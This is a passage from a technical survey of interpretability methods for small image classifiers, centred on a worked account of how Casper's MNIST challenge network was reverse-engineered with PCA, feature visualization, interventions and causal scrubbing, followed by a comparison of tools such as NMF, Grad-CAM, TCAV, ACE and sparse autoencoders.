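In earlier layers, the effect of a unit depends on the layers after it. Melander and colleagues estimate this effect with integrated gradients, which change the input in small steps from a baseline to the actual image. The method multiplies the change in the unit's activation at each step by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit, then adds up the products across all steps. If an output rises with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 3 is zero. The integrated gradient still gives a contribution of 1, because it includes the part of the path where the output was rising. Over a whole layer, the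 contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, apart from the error due to the limited number of steps.

One study calculated contributions to the highest logit in ResNet-50, a large network, for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. It summed each channel's contributions over all positions, then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together, called modes. For comparison, it trained the same kind of autoencoder on activations. The two reconstructed their inputs almost equally well, with average R² values of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations.

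The researchers compared contribution modes with activation modes by changing the network. For each class, they chose the mode that correlated best with it and set that mode's strongest channels to zero. In a second experiment, they kept only those channels. They measured accuracy on the target class and on a random other class. Contribution modes produced a larger gap between the two accuracies, and fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate correct answers for the target class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but had little effect on other classes.

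This test gives better causal evidence than a set of matching images, and the other class is a sensible control for general damage to the network. But the test also favours contributions, because a contribution estimates the effect of raising a unit from its baseline to its actual value, which is roughly the reverse of setting it to zero. Replacing the channels' values with values from other images would be a more independent test.

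The experiment also removes whole channels rather than modes. It shows that modes help to choose important channels, but it doesn't show whether the network uses each mode as a unit. For the modes, Melander and colleagues kept only positive contributions, so the channels that count against a class are missing. In the four-image example, this would discard the −5 from channel 2.

Melander and colleagues' check with repeated seeds has a similar limit. They added together all the modes that correlated with a class before comparing seeds, and the results were nearly identical. The total for each class was therefore stable, but the individual modes could have divided it differently from seed to seed. They also found that settings which produced different numbers of modes for the black widow class gave very similar totals.

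They also applied the method to a three-layer convolutional network with eight channels in each of its first two layers, which is far closer in size to a digit classifier. It predicts the responses of retinal cells instead of classifying images. Modes from the two layers grouped the cells in much the same way, which is evidence that the layers are consistent but doesn't test causal effects. In a small classifier, one could directly measure the effect of resampling every channel and check the estimated contributions against the results.

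## Worked case: recovering the hidden labelling rule of an MNIST network

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a small convolutional network that he had trained on MNIST digits with made-up labels, and challenged others to recover the labelling rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published a solution in May. They began with a PCA of the penultimate layer and finished with causal scrubbing. The case therefore shows a decomposition and its tests applied to one small classifier, and Casper could check the answer.

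### The challenge

Casper's rule put about half of the MNIST images in class 1 and the rest in class 0. These class names are arbitrary and don't refer to the digits. He trained the network on 50,000 images, and it reached 95.58% accuracy on the test set. Contestants got the weights, the test accuracy and, as a hint, a single MNIST image of a handwritten one. They were also told that one sentence could describe the rule. They could download the MNIST images but not Casper's labels. To win, they had to find the rule and explain, with evidence, how the network computed it.

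In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper wrote that he set the task because he thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, had relied too much on networks and tasks that researchers picked for themselves. In his challenge, solvers could not choose a task that suited their tools.

Heimersheim published the solution under the name StefanHex in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). The network has two rounds of convolution, ReLU and pooling, which reduce an image to 400 numbers. These pass through a dense layer of 200 units, another ReLU, and a final layer that computes two logits, one per class. The prediction depends only on the logit difference, class 1 minus class 0.

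### A V in the first two components

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran PCA on the 200 units, with one row per image. Two components accounted for about 90% of the variance. Plotted on these two components, the images formed a V, with nearly every point on one of its two straight arms. Class 0 images were at the corner of the V, and class 1 images lay along both arms.

The first component gives an image's position between the tips of the left and right arms, and the second gives its height above the corner. Because neither component points along an arm, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fitted each arm's direction separately with a quick linear regression.

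A layer with two units is enough to show how the V arises. Suppose unit A responds to one pattern and unit B to another, no image contains both, and the logit difference is A + B − 1:

| Activations (A, B) | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2.83 | 1.13 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 1.41 | −0.28 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.70 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | −1.41 | −0.28 | 1 |
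| (0, 4) | −2.83 | 1.13 | 3 |

Component 1 is A minus B, up to scale, and accounts for 78% of the variance. Component 2 is A plus B and accounts for the other 22%, but it alone determines the class. Keeping only component 1 makes the logit difference 1.4 for every image, which puts them all in class 1.

The real network probably has the same weakness. Its logit-difference direction ran along the vertical axis of the V, close to the second component. The last layer can only take a weighted sum, so it could not separate the middle of the V from both ends using the first component alone.

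K-means with two clusters, one per class, would also fail in the toy layer, because the best solution puts (0, 0) in the same cluster as one of the arms. Three clusters would separate (0, 0) from the two arms, but a two-class problem gives no reason to try three.

### From the arms to two templates

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn still could not say what the arms represented, so they used feature visualization, which generates an input image that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction. Their first images, for the PCA components, the arms and the logit difference, were not very clear.

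In this network, the pictures for the 200 individual units were easier to interpret than those for directions, the reverse of the usual argument for decomposition. Many showed either a one or an inverted one, dark where the ordinary one is bright. The units that showed a one had positive weights on both components, so they pointed along the right arm. The units that showed an inverted one had a negative weight on the first component and a positive weight on the second, so they pointed along the left arm. PCA sorted the units into these two groups and showed that either group could produce class 1.

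Every unit with a noticeable effect pushed the prediction towards class 1. Class 0 was simply the network's answer when neither group responded strongly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then placed specific images on the plot. The hint image was the furthest point on the right arm. The furthest MNIST image on the left arm was a handwritten zero, but this did not help them. Finally, they inverted the hint, replacing each brightness t with 1 − t, and the result matched the direction of the left arm.

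Top images can mislead. The most extreme MNIST image on the left arm is a 0, so a person who labelled the arm from that image might have called it a 0 detector. Plenty of other 0s would probably have supported the mistake, because a 0 has many bright pixels and few of them fall where the 1 has its stroke. The inverted 1 resembles no digit in MNIST, so only an image from outside the dataset could show that it fitted better.

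### The rule

Let x be an image and t the hint, with brightness between 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn scored each image by its similarity to the hint minus its similarity to the inverted hint, measuring similarity by the dot product. Since x·t − x·(1 − t) = 2x·(t − 0.5), this is equivalent to using the score

s = Σ xᵢ(tᵢ − 0.5),

where the sum runs over the pixels. An image belongs to class 1 if s is above an upper cut-off or below a lower one, and to class 0 if s lies between them. Images clearly like either template are therefore class 1, and the rest are class 0. (The summary at the top of the solution post prints "class 0" for both groups by mistake.) About 17,000 images fell at the end near the one, 14,000 at the end near the inverted one and 29,000 in between.

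This rule matched 96.2% of the network's own labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found it by trial and error, checking whether each candidate's score cleanly separated the network's two classes and how closely it followed the first PCA component. The second check gave them a continuous measure of progress, unlike a count of matching labels.

Casper later revealed that he had used the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute brightness differences between an image and the hint. Small and large distances meant class 1, and medium distances meant class 0. This looks like a different rule, but it is almost the same one. Wherever at least one of xᵢ and tᵢ is exactly 0 or 1,

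|xᵢ − tᵢ| = tᵢ − 2xᵢ(tᵢ − 0.5).

If that holds at every pixel, the distance equals Σtᵢ − 2s, so a smaller distance means a higher score. The two rules differ only at pixels that are grey in both images, and most grey pixels in MNIST digits are at the edges of strokes.

The formula also counts a completely black image as "like a one". Such an image has s = 0, which is above both of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's cut-offs (−17,305 and −7,762, whose size implies that x is on a scale from 0 to 255), so it falls in class 1. Casper's distance also favours class 1 for a black image, because the hint has few bright pixels that a black image would lack. A thin, faint digit can therefore be "like a one" even if it overlaps little with a one. Running a black image through the network would be a useful test, since the name "1-detector" gives no reason to expect a response to it.

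Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that no simple rule was likely to do much better than 96.2%, because the network was wrong on about 4.4% of the test images. This is sensible, since even Casper's exact rule could match the network's labels only as often as the network was right. The comparison is slightly loose, though, because their counts add up to 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's training set, and the network may be more accurate on images it trained on.

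### Silencing the two groups

The evidence so far was a plot, a set of pictures and a good match between labels. Another mechanism could have produced the same labels, so Heimersheim added interventions after the hackathon where the pair found the rule. Of the 200 units, 48 were classed as detecting the one, 31 as detecting the inverted one and 121 as doing nothing useful.

They first tried to switch the detectors off by setting them to zero. Zeroing the inverted-one detectors made the network assign almost every image to class 1. These units' resting level was below zero, so setting them to zero partly switched them on.

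Replacing each unit's activation with its lowest value in the dataset solved the problem. Silencing either group now lowered the logit difference, as the hypothesis predicted. The sharper prediction was that each group should matter only for its own kind of image:

| Units silenced | Images nearer the one | Images nearer the inverted one |
|---|---|---|
| 48 one detectors | Agreement falls to about 50% | Hardly any change |
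| 31 inverted-one detectors | Hardly any change | Agreement falls to about 50% |
| Both groups | Performance destroyed | Performance destroyed |

Agreement is the share of images that keep their original label. This crossed pattern is strong evidence because each group is a control for the other. If silencing dozens of units only did general damage to the network, agreement would fall for both kinds of image.

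Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attribute the 50% figure to random chance, but the network is probably not guessing. When the relevant group is inactive, the network should assign class 0 to every image in that half of the data, and about half of those images were originally labelled class 0.

### Causal scrubbing

Their last test was causal scrubbing, with a different rule for each group of units about which images could supply replacement activations:

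- A useless unit could take its activation from any image.
- A detector that should be inactive for the current image took its activation from a random image for which it should also be inactive.
- A detector that should be active took its activation from an image with a similar score s.

With all these swaps made at once, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn varied the allowed difference between scores from 0.01% to 10%, and agreement fell below 93% only at settings above 1%. The looser settings matter most because they allow swaps between images that differ more.

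Swapping the useless units tests very little because they are, by hypothesis, never active, so the result depends mainly on the other 79 units. Swapping every unit at random would still preserve about half of the labels. Relative to that baseline, the explanation recovers about 86–88% of the performance.

The roughly 6% of the network's behaviour left unexplained may not require a third mechanism. The rule and the network give different labels on 3.8% of images, and scrubbing uses the rule to choose the replacements. If the same mismatch rate applies independently to the replacement images, the network would give an original and its replacement the same label in 0.962² + 0.038² ≈ 93% of cases, even if the grouping of units were perfect. This estimate is rough because a real swap combines detectors from different images, but it suggests that most of the loss comes from the imperfect match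 between the rule and the network.

### Would NMF have found the arms directly?

NMF would probably have found the two arms without the separate regression, although this is an inference, not a reported result. In the toy layer, NMF with two components returns exactly the two arms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives the corner a score of zero on both. The real data look similarly favourable because most images activate one group of detectors or neither, so each part appears alone in many images.

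The main doubt is whether the activations are non-negative. The list of layers shows a ReLU after the 200 units. A unit that is sometimes inactive has a minimum of zero after a ReLU, so setting it to zero would be the same as setting it to its minimum. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn got very different results from the two interventions and describe the baseline as below zero, so the values they changed were apparently not ordinary ReLU outputs.

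Subtracting each unit's minimum from its column before running NMF would be a simple precaution. This removes any negative numbers and should also move the corner of the V close to the origin. Without the shift, NMF might have to use a component to represent the resting level that all images share.

With NMF, the user would still have to choose the number of components, and the evidence for choosing two comes from the PCA plot. With five components, NMF might split each arm into strong and weak responses or into variants of the template. The user would also still have to look at the same pictures and make the same guess to label the left arm "inverted one".

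### The hint, and Casper's verdict

Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and thought the causal scrubbing was its most compelling evidence. He had expected the challenge to remain unsolved for longer. Several other people who tried one or both of his challenges told him they had got stuck.

He regretted giving the hint because it allowed one person to find the labelling rule by playing with the model, without examining its internals. Recovering the rule therefore doesn't prove that anyone needed the decomposition. The stronger evidence for PCA is that it led to a division of the units that interventions supported, and the rule alone would not have provided that division.

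Casper was nevertheless confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. The plot partly supports him, because the hint was the most extreme image on the right arm and anyone who inspected the extremes would have found it. The left arm would have been harder, because its most extreme image was the misleading zero and the solvers identified the template by inverting a picture they already had.

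Casper's companion challenge gives a reason not to generalize from this success. It used a transformer trained to classify pairs of numbers. The same two people explained much of how the network worked but argued that nobody could recover the labelling rule from it. Casper accepted this with a qualification. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* disputes his view that the network had no coherent algorithm.

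Casper also called both challenges completely toy and moved on to ImageNet networks with trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misclassify an image. With the best existing tool, people picked the correct trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on the contest that followed, after which it was still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

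### A second solution, from the weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*) recovered a version of the rule without any images or hint, but from a different network. They describe the rule as high cosine similarity to the target image or to its inverse, and trained their own network on it. That network contains a bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying ReLU to one.

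Leaving out the biases, the logit difference of such a layer can be written as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where the directions v are perpendicular and come from an eigendecomposition of a matrix built from the weights. Pearce and colleagues found one large positive eigenvalue λ, and its direction was enough to do the task. Two weaker directions seemed to fit details of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularization.

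One direction can do the work of two arms because of the square, which is large for a strong positive match and for a strong negative one. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule also fits this form. Their cut-offs are equally far from −12,533.5, so an image is in class 1 exactly when

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5².

The left side is the square of a weighted sum plus a constant, which is what a bilinear layer with biases computes. Pearce and colleagues found that biases helped greatly on this task, which they attribute to the need for a learned threshold.

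A squared score is a natural way to compute a rule with two opposite templates, so the result is neat partly because the layer suits the task. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not work on Casper's original network. Their result shows that a network can implement this kind of rule with a single direction, but it can't confirm or refute the two groups of units that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found.

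## Comparison with interpretability tools built for large models

PCA revealed the two arms of the V in Casper's MNIST network, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed optimized images to work out what the arms meant. Researchers refined that technique on large classifiers of photographs. Activation atlases, saliency maps, Network Dissection, TCAV and ACE are also usually applied to such classifiers. Researchers adopted large sparse autoencoders for image networks from work on language models. Many of these tools need detailed pictures, labelled concepts or huge numbers of images, which MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't provide. But a person can inspect every unit of a small network, and a short program can often label simple images.

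### Feature visualization

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels x of an image in small gradient steps to maximize

f(x) − λR(x),

where f is the activation of the chosen unit or direction, R is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The method needs gradients but no dataset. *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied it to many layers of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network also known as InceptionV1.

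Without a penalty, the optimized image is often meaningless to people. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another ImageNet network. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but people can't recognize anything in it. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) reports the same problem with brain scans. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a network confidently classified unrecognizable images as digits from 0 to 9.

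The corners of MNIST images are black in practically every training example. If a channel has zero activation over plain black, training changes the dense layer's weights on that channel's corner cells only through weight decay, so they otherwise keep their random starting values. The optimizer can still change the corner pixels, and it will produce a pattern determined by those random weights. Limiting the optimization to pixels that vary in the dataset would avoid this.

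In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) clustered the units of small MNIST networks with three convolutional layers, and of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Filan then optimized images to activate the resulting groups, and compared them with random groups of the same size from the same layer. In the CIFAR-10 networks, a single image could activate a group with correlated activations roughly twice as strongly as a random group. In the MNIST networks, images activated such groups slightly less strongly than random ones. Filan did not test whether people could interpret the images.

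Casper's network is still the best evidence that optimized images can be readable on a small digit classifier. For many of its units, the optimized image showed a one or an inverted one. It was a favourable case because the labelling rule compared each image with a template.

Real images may be a better choice than optimized ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine ImageNet-scale networks. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimized images were less helpful in every network tested with them. The study did not test them on the two vision transformers, because no generally accepted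 way of optimizing images for those models existed.

The 80% figure applies only to photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs with two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply. It fell nearly to chance when the examples were optimized images. A label based on a unit's top images may therefore describe little of its ordinary behaviour, and the same is probably true of a label based on a component's top images.

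### NMF on a game-playing network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared optimized images with NMF on a compact network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network takes a single 64 by 64 colour image and outputs scores for nine actions and a value, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for time. It isn't a classifier, but it is close in size to the simple digit network. The CoinRun network has five convolutional layers of 16 or 32 channels and about 360,000 parameters.

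Beyond the first layer, optimized images showed only featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried penalizing extreme colours, optimizing combinations of channels, and retraining the network with noisy images and randomly generated characters. None of these changes made a noticeable difference. They suspect that the network recognizes objects from small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the game's narrow range of images but behave unpredictably on anything else, including the images an optimizer produces.

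Filan had similar trouble with a network of about 3.3 million parameters that predicts rewards in CoinRun. The optimized images had predicted rewards averaging 700, far above the highest real reward of 10, but they didn't make clear what the network was detecting.

NMF with real images worked much better. Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand game frames through the network and factored the third convolutional layer's activations, with one row per position, into 16 components. They looked at the image patches that scored highest on each component. Most components were easy to label as something like "coin" or "step", although four of the 16 labels contain an "or", as in "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Patches from a 64-pixel image can therefore be recognizable, but this doesn't show whether patches from 28-pixel digits can be.

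Some components also responded to different features in different parts of the frame. The coin component, for example, also responded to the display of the player's speed in the top left corner. Hilton and colleagues discovered this by finding the highest-scoring frame separately for each position. The same check would suit MNIST, where the digits are centred, so some strokes are common in one part of the frame and rare in another.

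NMF worked better still on a table of contributions to the value, an approach close to Melander and colleagues' contribution decomposition. To test the resulting components, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights to ignore one direction at a time. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised it to 32.20%, so the edit had only about 39% of that effect. The network did use this component specifically to detect buzzsaws, but it also had other ways of detecting them.

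### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in one layer, where the network detects objects. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects from level to level. They proposed that a network tends to develop interpretable features for a kind of pattern if and only if its training data vary enough in that kind of pattern, which they called the diversity hypothesis. They reasoned that a network with little variety in its training data can memorize details instead of learning features that work on new data.

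To test the idea, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently rated eight features per network, and the table gives the mean and range of the four ratings for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
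| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The overall trend is large enough to be visible despite considerable noise. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

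The rating criteria are a bigger problem because they treated background objects as irrelevant. A feature scored well if it focused consistently on the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. But a network that has memorized 100 levels may use the background to estimate how far the player has got. A feature that revealed this would explain a bad strategy well but get a low rating. Some of the trend may therefore reflect how sensibly the networks play rather than how easy they are to understand.

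No later study seems to have repeated the experiment, but Zimmermann and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret overall than networks trained on about a million. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a million varied photographs may already be diverse enough. Saini and Papalexakis varied the amount of MNIST training data, but they measured NMF error, not interpretability.

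If the hypothesis holds for classifiers, an easy dataset could make a network harder to interpret. MNIST images vary in stroke shape but hardly at all in background or brightness, while CIFAR-10 images vary in shape, background and brightness. One could test this at little expense by training the same small classifier on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 digits and asking people to match each component to new example patches. The raters shouldn't know which network a component comes from or have to judge whether the network's strategy is sensible.

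### Grad-CAM and other saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of one image that matter for one output. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of a class score with respect to every activation in a convolutional layer. It averages each channel's gradients over all positions to get that channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

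Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over positions, which can make its heatmaps misleading in small networks. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 in an upper cell and 1 in a lower cell, and the class score is 2 × upper − 1 × lower. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks both cells equally, although the lower cell reduces the class score. This can't happen in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because the network averages each channel over positions before computing the class scores, which makes the gradient the same everywhere. Many small classifiers instead feed the grid straight into a dense layer with different weights for each cell. For these classifiers, it is safer to multiply each activation by its own gradient, which gives 2 and −1 in this example.

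The last convolutional layer's grid can also be too coarse for small images. In VGG16, this grid is 14 by 14 for a 224-pixel photograph but only 2 by 2 for a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. A heatmap with four cells can't separate an animal's head from its body. Manovi's VGG16 had a 14 by 14 grid in that layer on CIFAR-10, which implies that the input images were enlarged, but enlarging an image adds no detail. An earlier layer gives a finer map but detects simpler patterns. The simple digit network doesn't have this problem because its only convolutional layer still has a 14 by 14 grid after pooling.

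A saliency map shows where the evidence lies in a particular image, which is a clear advantage over a global component. A component's score map shows where its pattern occurs, but not which occurrence affected the class. Fel found that saliency maps were good enough to reveal biases in simple settings, but not to explain complex ones. A map could show that a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified a ship by the water around it, whereas most maps on MNIST would probably mark part of the digit, which is less informative.

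The sign of a saliency value can also be misleading. Hilton and colleagues found a buzzsaw detector that raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next, which they think is due to correlated features. If a coin and a long wall always appear together and should jointly add 2% to the value, the network can give each of them 1%, or give the coin 3% and the wall −1%. The total is the same, but the second split makes the wall look unfavorable.

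### Activation atlases

An activation atlas is a map of the activation patterns in a layer. The method collects activations from many images, places similar ones close together on a plane, divides the plane into cells, and averages the activations in each cell. It then optimizes an image to match each average. This last step has all the problems of feature visualization, so on a small network it makes sense to show the real image patches whose activations are closest to each average instead.

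*How Neural Networks Learn to See*, a personal project, takes a simpler approach with a small Fashion-MNIST network. It flattens each layer's activations for 5,000 test images and plots each image as a coloured point using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points together. The ten classes overlap in the first convolutional layer and form mostly separate clusters in the last hidden layer. The plots show where the classes separate, but not which patterns separate them. Bags form an isolated cluster, but UMAP can distort the distances between groups, so this is weak evidence that the network represents bags as especially different from the other classes.

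### Network Dissection and TCAV

Network Dissection and TCAV start from concepts that a person has already named. Network Dissection compares the area where a channel is strongly active with the area that a concept covers in labelled images, and scores the match as the overlap divided by the total area the two cover. Network Dissection needs an outline of every concept in every image, but standard MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels give only the class.

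Small images also make the match very sensitive to position. If a stroke is 2 pixels wide and the active area has the same shape but is shifted 1 pixel to the side, the overlap is one third of their combined area. For a stroke 16 pixels wide in a larger image, the overlap after the same shift is 88%. Adjacent cells in the digit network's grid are 2 pixels apart, so 1-pixel errors are hard to avoid.

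Network Dissection examines one channel at a time, so it can miss a concept represented across several channels. Schwalbe describes a successor, Net2Vec, that looks for weighted combinations of channels.

TCAV needs example images but no outlines. It trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images with and without a concept, then counts how often a small step in the separating direction would raise the class score. This lets a user test whether a specific concept, such as stroke thickness, affects the score for the digit one. PCA might never return a thickness component, or might mix thickness with digit size.

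The lack of concept labels is less of an obstacle for digits than for photographs. A program can measure stroke thickness, and can find loops by looking for black regions enclosed by white pixels. CIFAR-10 is harder because nobody can write a short program that finds fur or wheels. The closest direct evidence comes from Schmalwasser and colleagues' Elements experiment, in which concept directions worked well on the kind of images they came from but could transfer poorly to others.

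Two precautions matter on small networks. First, the flattened convolutional layer has 6,272 activations, so a linear classifier can nearly always separate 100 images perfectly, even with random labels. Accuracy on new images is the test of whether the direction is meaningful. Second, TCAV's count is uninformative in the penultimate layer, where the size of the change in the logit is a better measure. The logits are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so the same step changes a given logit by the same amount for every image, and the count is 0% or 100% unless the change is exactly zero.

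### ACE

ACE finds concepts without labels by cutting the images of one class into segments, enlarging each segment to full size, running it through the network and clustering the activations. A segment a quarter as wide as the image contains up to 3,136 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide photograph, but at most 49 in a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image. Enlarging the MNIST segment makes a 2-pixel stroke 8 pixels wide, which is unlike anything the network saw in training.

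These figures suggest that ACE is a poor fit for 28-pixel images, although an experiment would still be needed to confirm this. Clustering the activations at single positions does a similar job without cutting out patches or enlarging them. The viewer can then see each patch in its original place, which should make it easier to recognize.

### Large sparse autoencoders

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on several later layers of InceptionV1. Each dictionary had 16 times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and each activation vector could use 32 of them. Each autoencoder was trained on about a billion activation vectors, ten from each image, or roughly 100 million images. ImageNet has only about a million images, so the training must have used most of them many times.

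The dictionaries contained directions for animals facing left, animals facing right and particular kinds of dog. According to Bozoukov, earlier work by Gorton also found curve detectors that researchers had missed in the same network. A decomposition with 10 or 20 components would have to merge many of these patterns. However, the labels come mainly from looking at example images and optimized images, and Bozoukov describes the optimized ones as abstract and hard to interpret.

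The recipe needs changing for the digit network's 32 channels. With 32 active directions per row, the autoencoder could reconstruct any row exactly, so the limit on active directions would no longer enforce sparsity. The 60,000 MNIST training images provide just under 12 million positions, about 1% of Bozoukov's total, and many are black. Some dictionary directions may never become active, a common problem that Bozoukov reduced by sharing weights between the encoder and the dictionary.

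Evidence from another compact network suggests that a large dictionary may not be worth the effort. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a 32-channel layer of a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Every interpretable feature in the autoencoders was already present in a single channel. For the features that predicted the network's moves, single channels scored 5.9% higher on average than the autoencoders on a measure that combines precision and recall.

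Hilton and colleagues likewise found that most of their NMF components were close to single channels. Both results are a good reason to check individual channels before fitting a dictionary, even though neither network is an image classifier and Raghu and colleagues found signals spread over several units in a CIFAR-10 network. If a single channel predicts a feature as well as any direction does, the decomposition adds nothing for that feature.

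### What the tools cost

Computation is rarely the main constraint on a small network. Feature visualization and PCA are both quick on the simple digit network. Filan used 100 optimization steps per image, so visualizing all 32 channels and 64 dense units would take 9,600 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. PCA of the same layers needs one forward pass for each of the 10,000 test images and no gradients.

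Human judgement costs more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the digit network's 96 channels and units would cost about $340, and testing ten components about $36. Testing a dictionary with 16 directions for each of the 32 channels would cost about $1,800, which removes much of the advantage of studying a small network.

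| Tool | Question it answers | Requirements | Fit to small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, NMF or clustering | Which patterns recur in a layer? | Many images; no gradients or labels; a person to name the patterns | Good |
| Feature visualization | Which image would activate this unit or direction most? | Gradients and usually an image penalty; no dataset | Mixed: readable in Casper's network, but not in CoinRun |
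| Activation atlas | Which patterns occur, and which are similar? | Many images, a two-dimensional layout and gradients | Reasonable with real patches instead of optimized images |
| Grad-CAM and other saliency maps | Where is the evidence in this image? | One image, one output and usually gradients | Good if the layer's grid is fine enough |
| Network Dissection | Which named concept matches this channel? | Outlines of the concepts in many images | Poor, unless a program can draw the outlines |
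| TCAV | Does a named concept affect this class? | Example images, a linear classifier and gradients | Good for digits; harder for CIFAR-10 |
| ACE | Which image segments recur in a class? | Images of one class, segmentation and clustering | Probably poor at 28 or 32 pixels |
| Large sparse autoencoder | Which of many overlapping features are present? | Millions of rows or more, extra training and a lot of inspection | Doubtful for layers with few channels |

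### Using the tools together

Several of these tools already contain a decomposition. ACE clusters activations, and a sparse autoencoder is itself a decomposition. Fel developed MACO, a feature visualization method, and used it to draw the concepts that CRAFT extracts with NMF. Hilton and colleagues' interface combines NMF, saliency and real example patches, so a user can see which objects appear in a frame and how each one affects the value.

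A similar combination would work for a digit classifier. NMF might return a component whose top patches look like parts of loops. TCAV can learn a separate loop direction from images that a program has labelled. If the two directions rank new images differently, "loop" is probably the wrong name for the component. A saliency map can show whether the network uses the loop in a particular 8, and resampling the component can test whether the prediction depends on that component.
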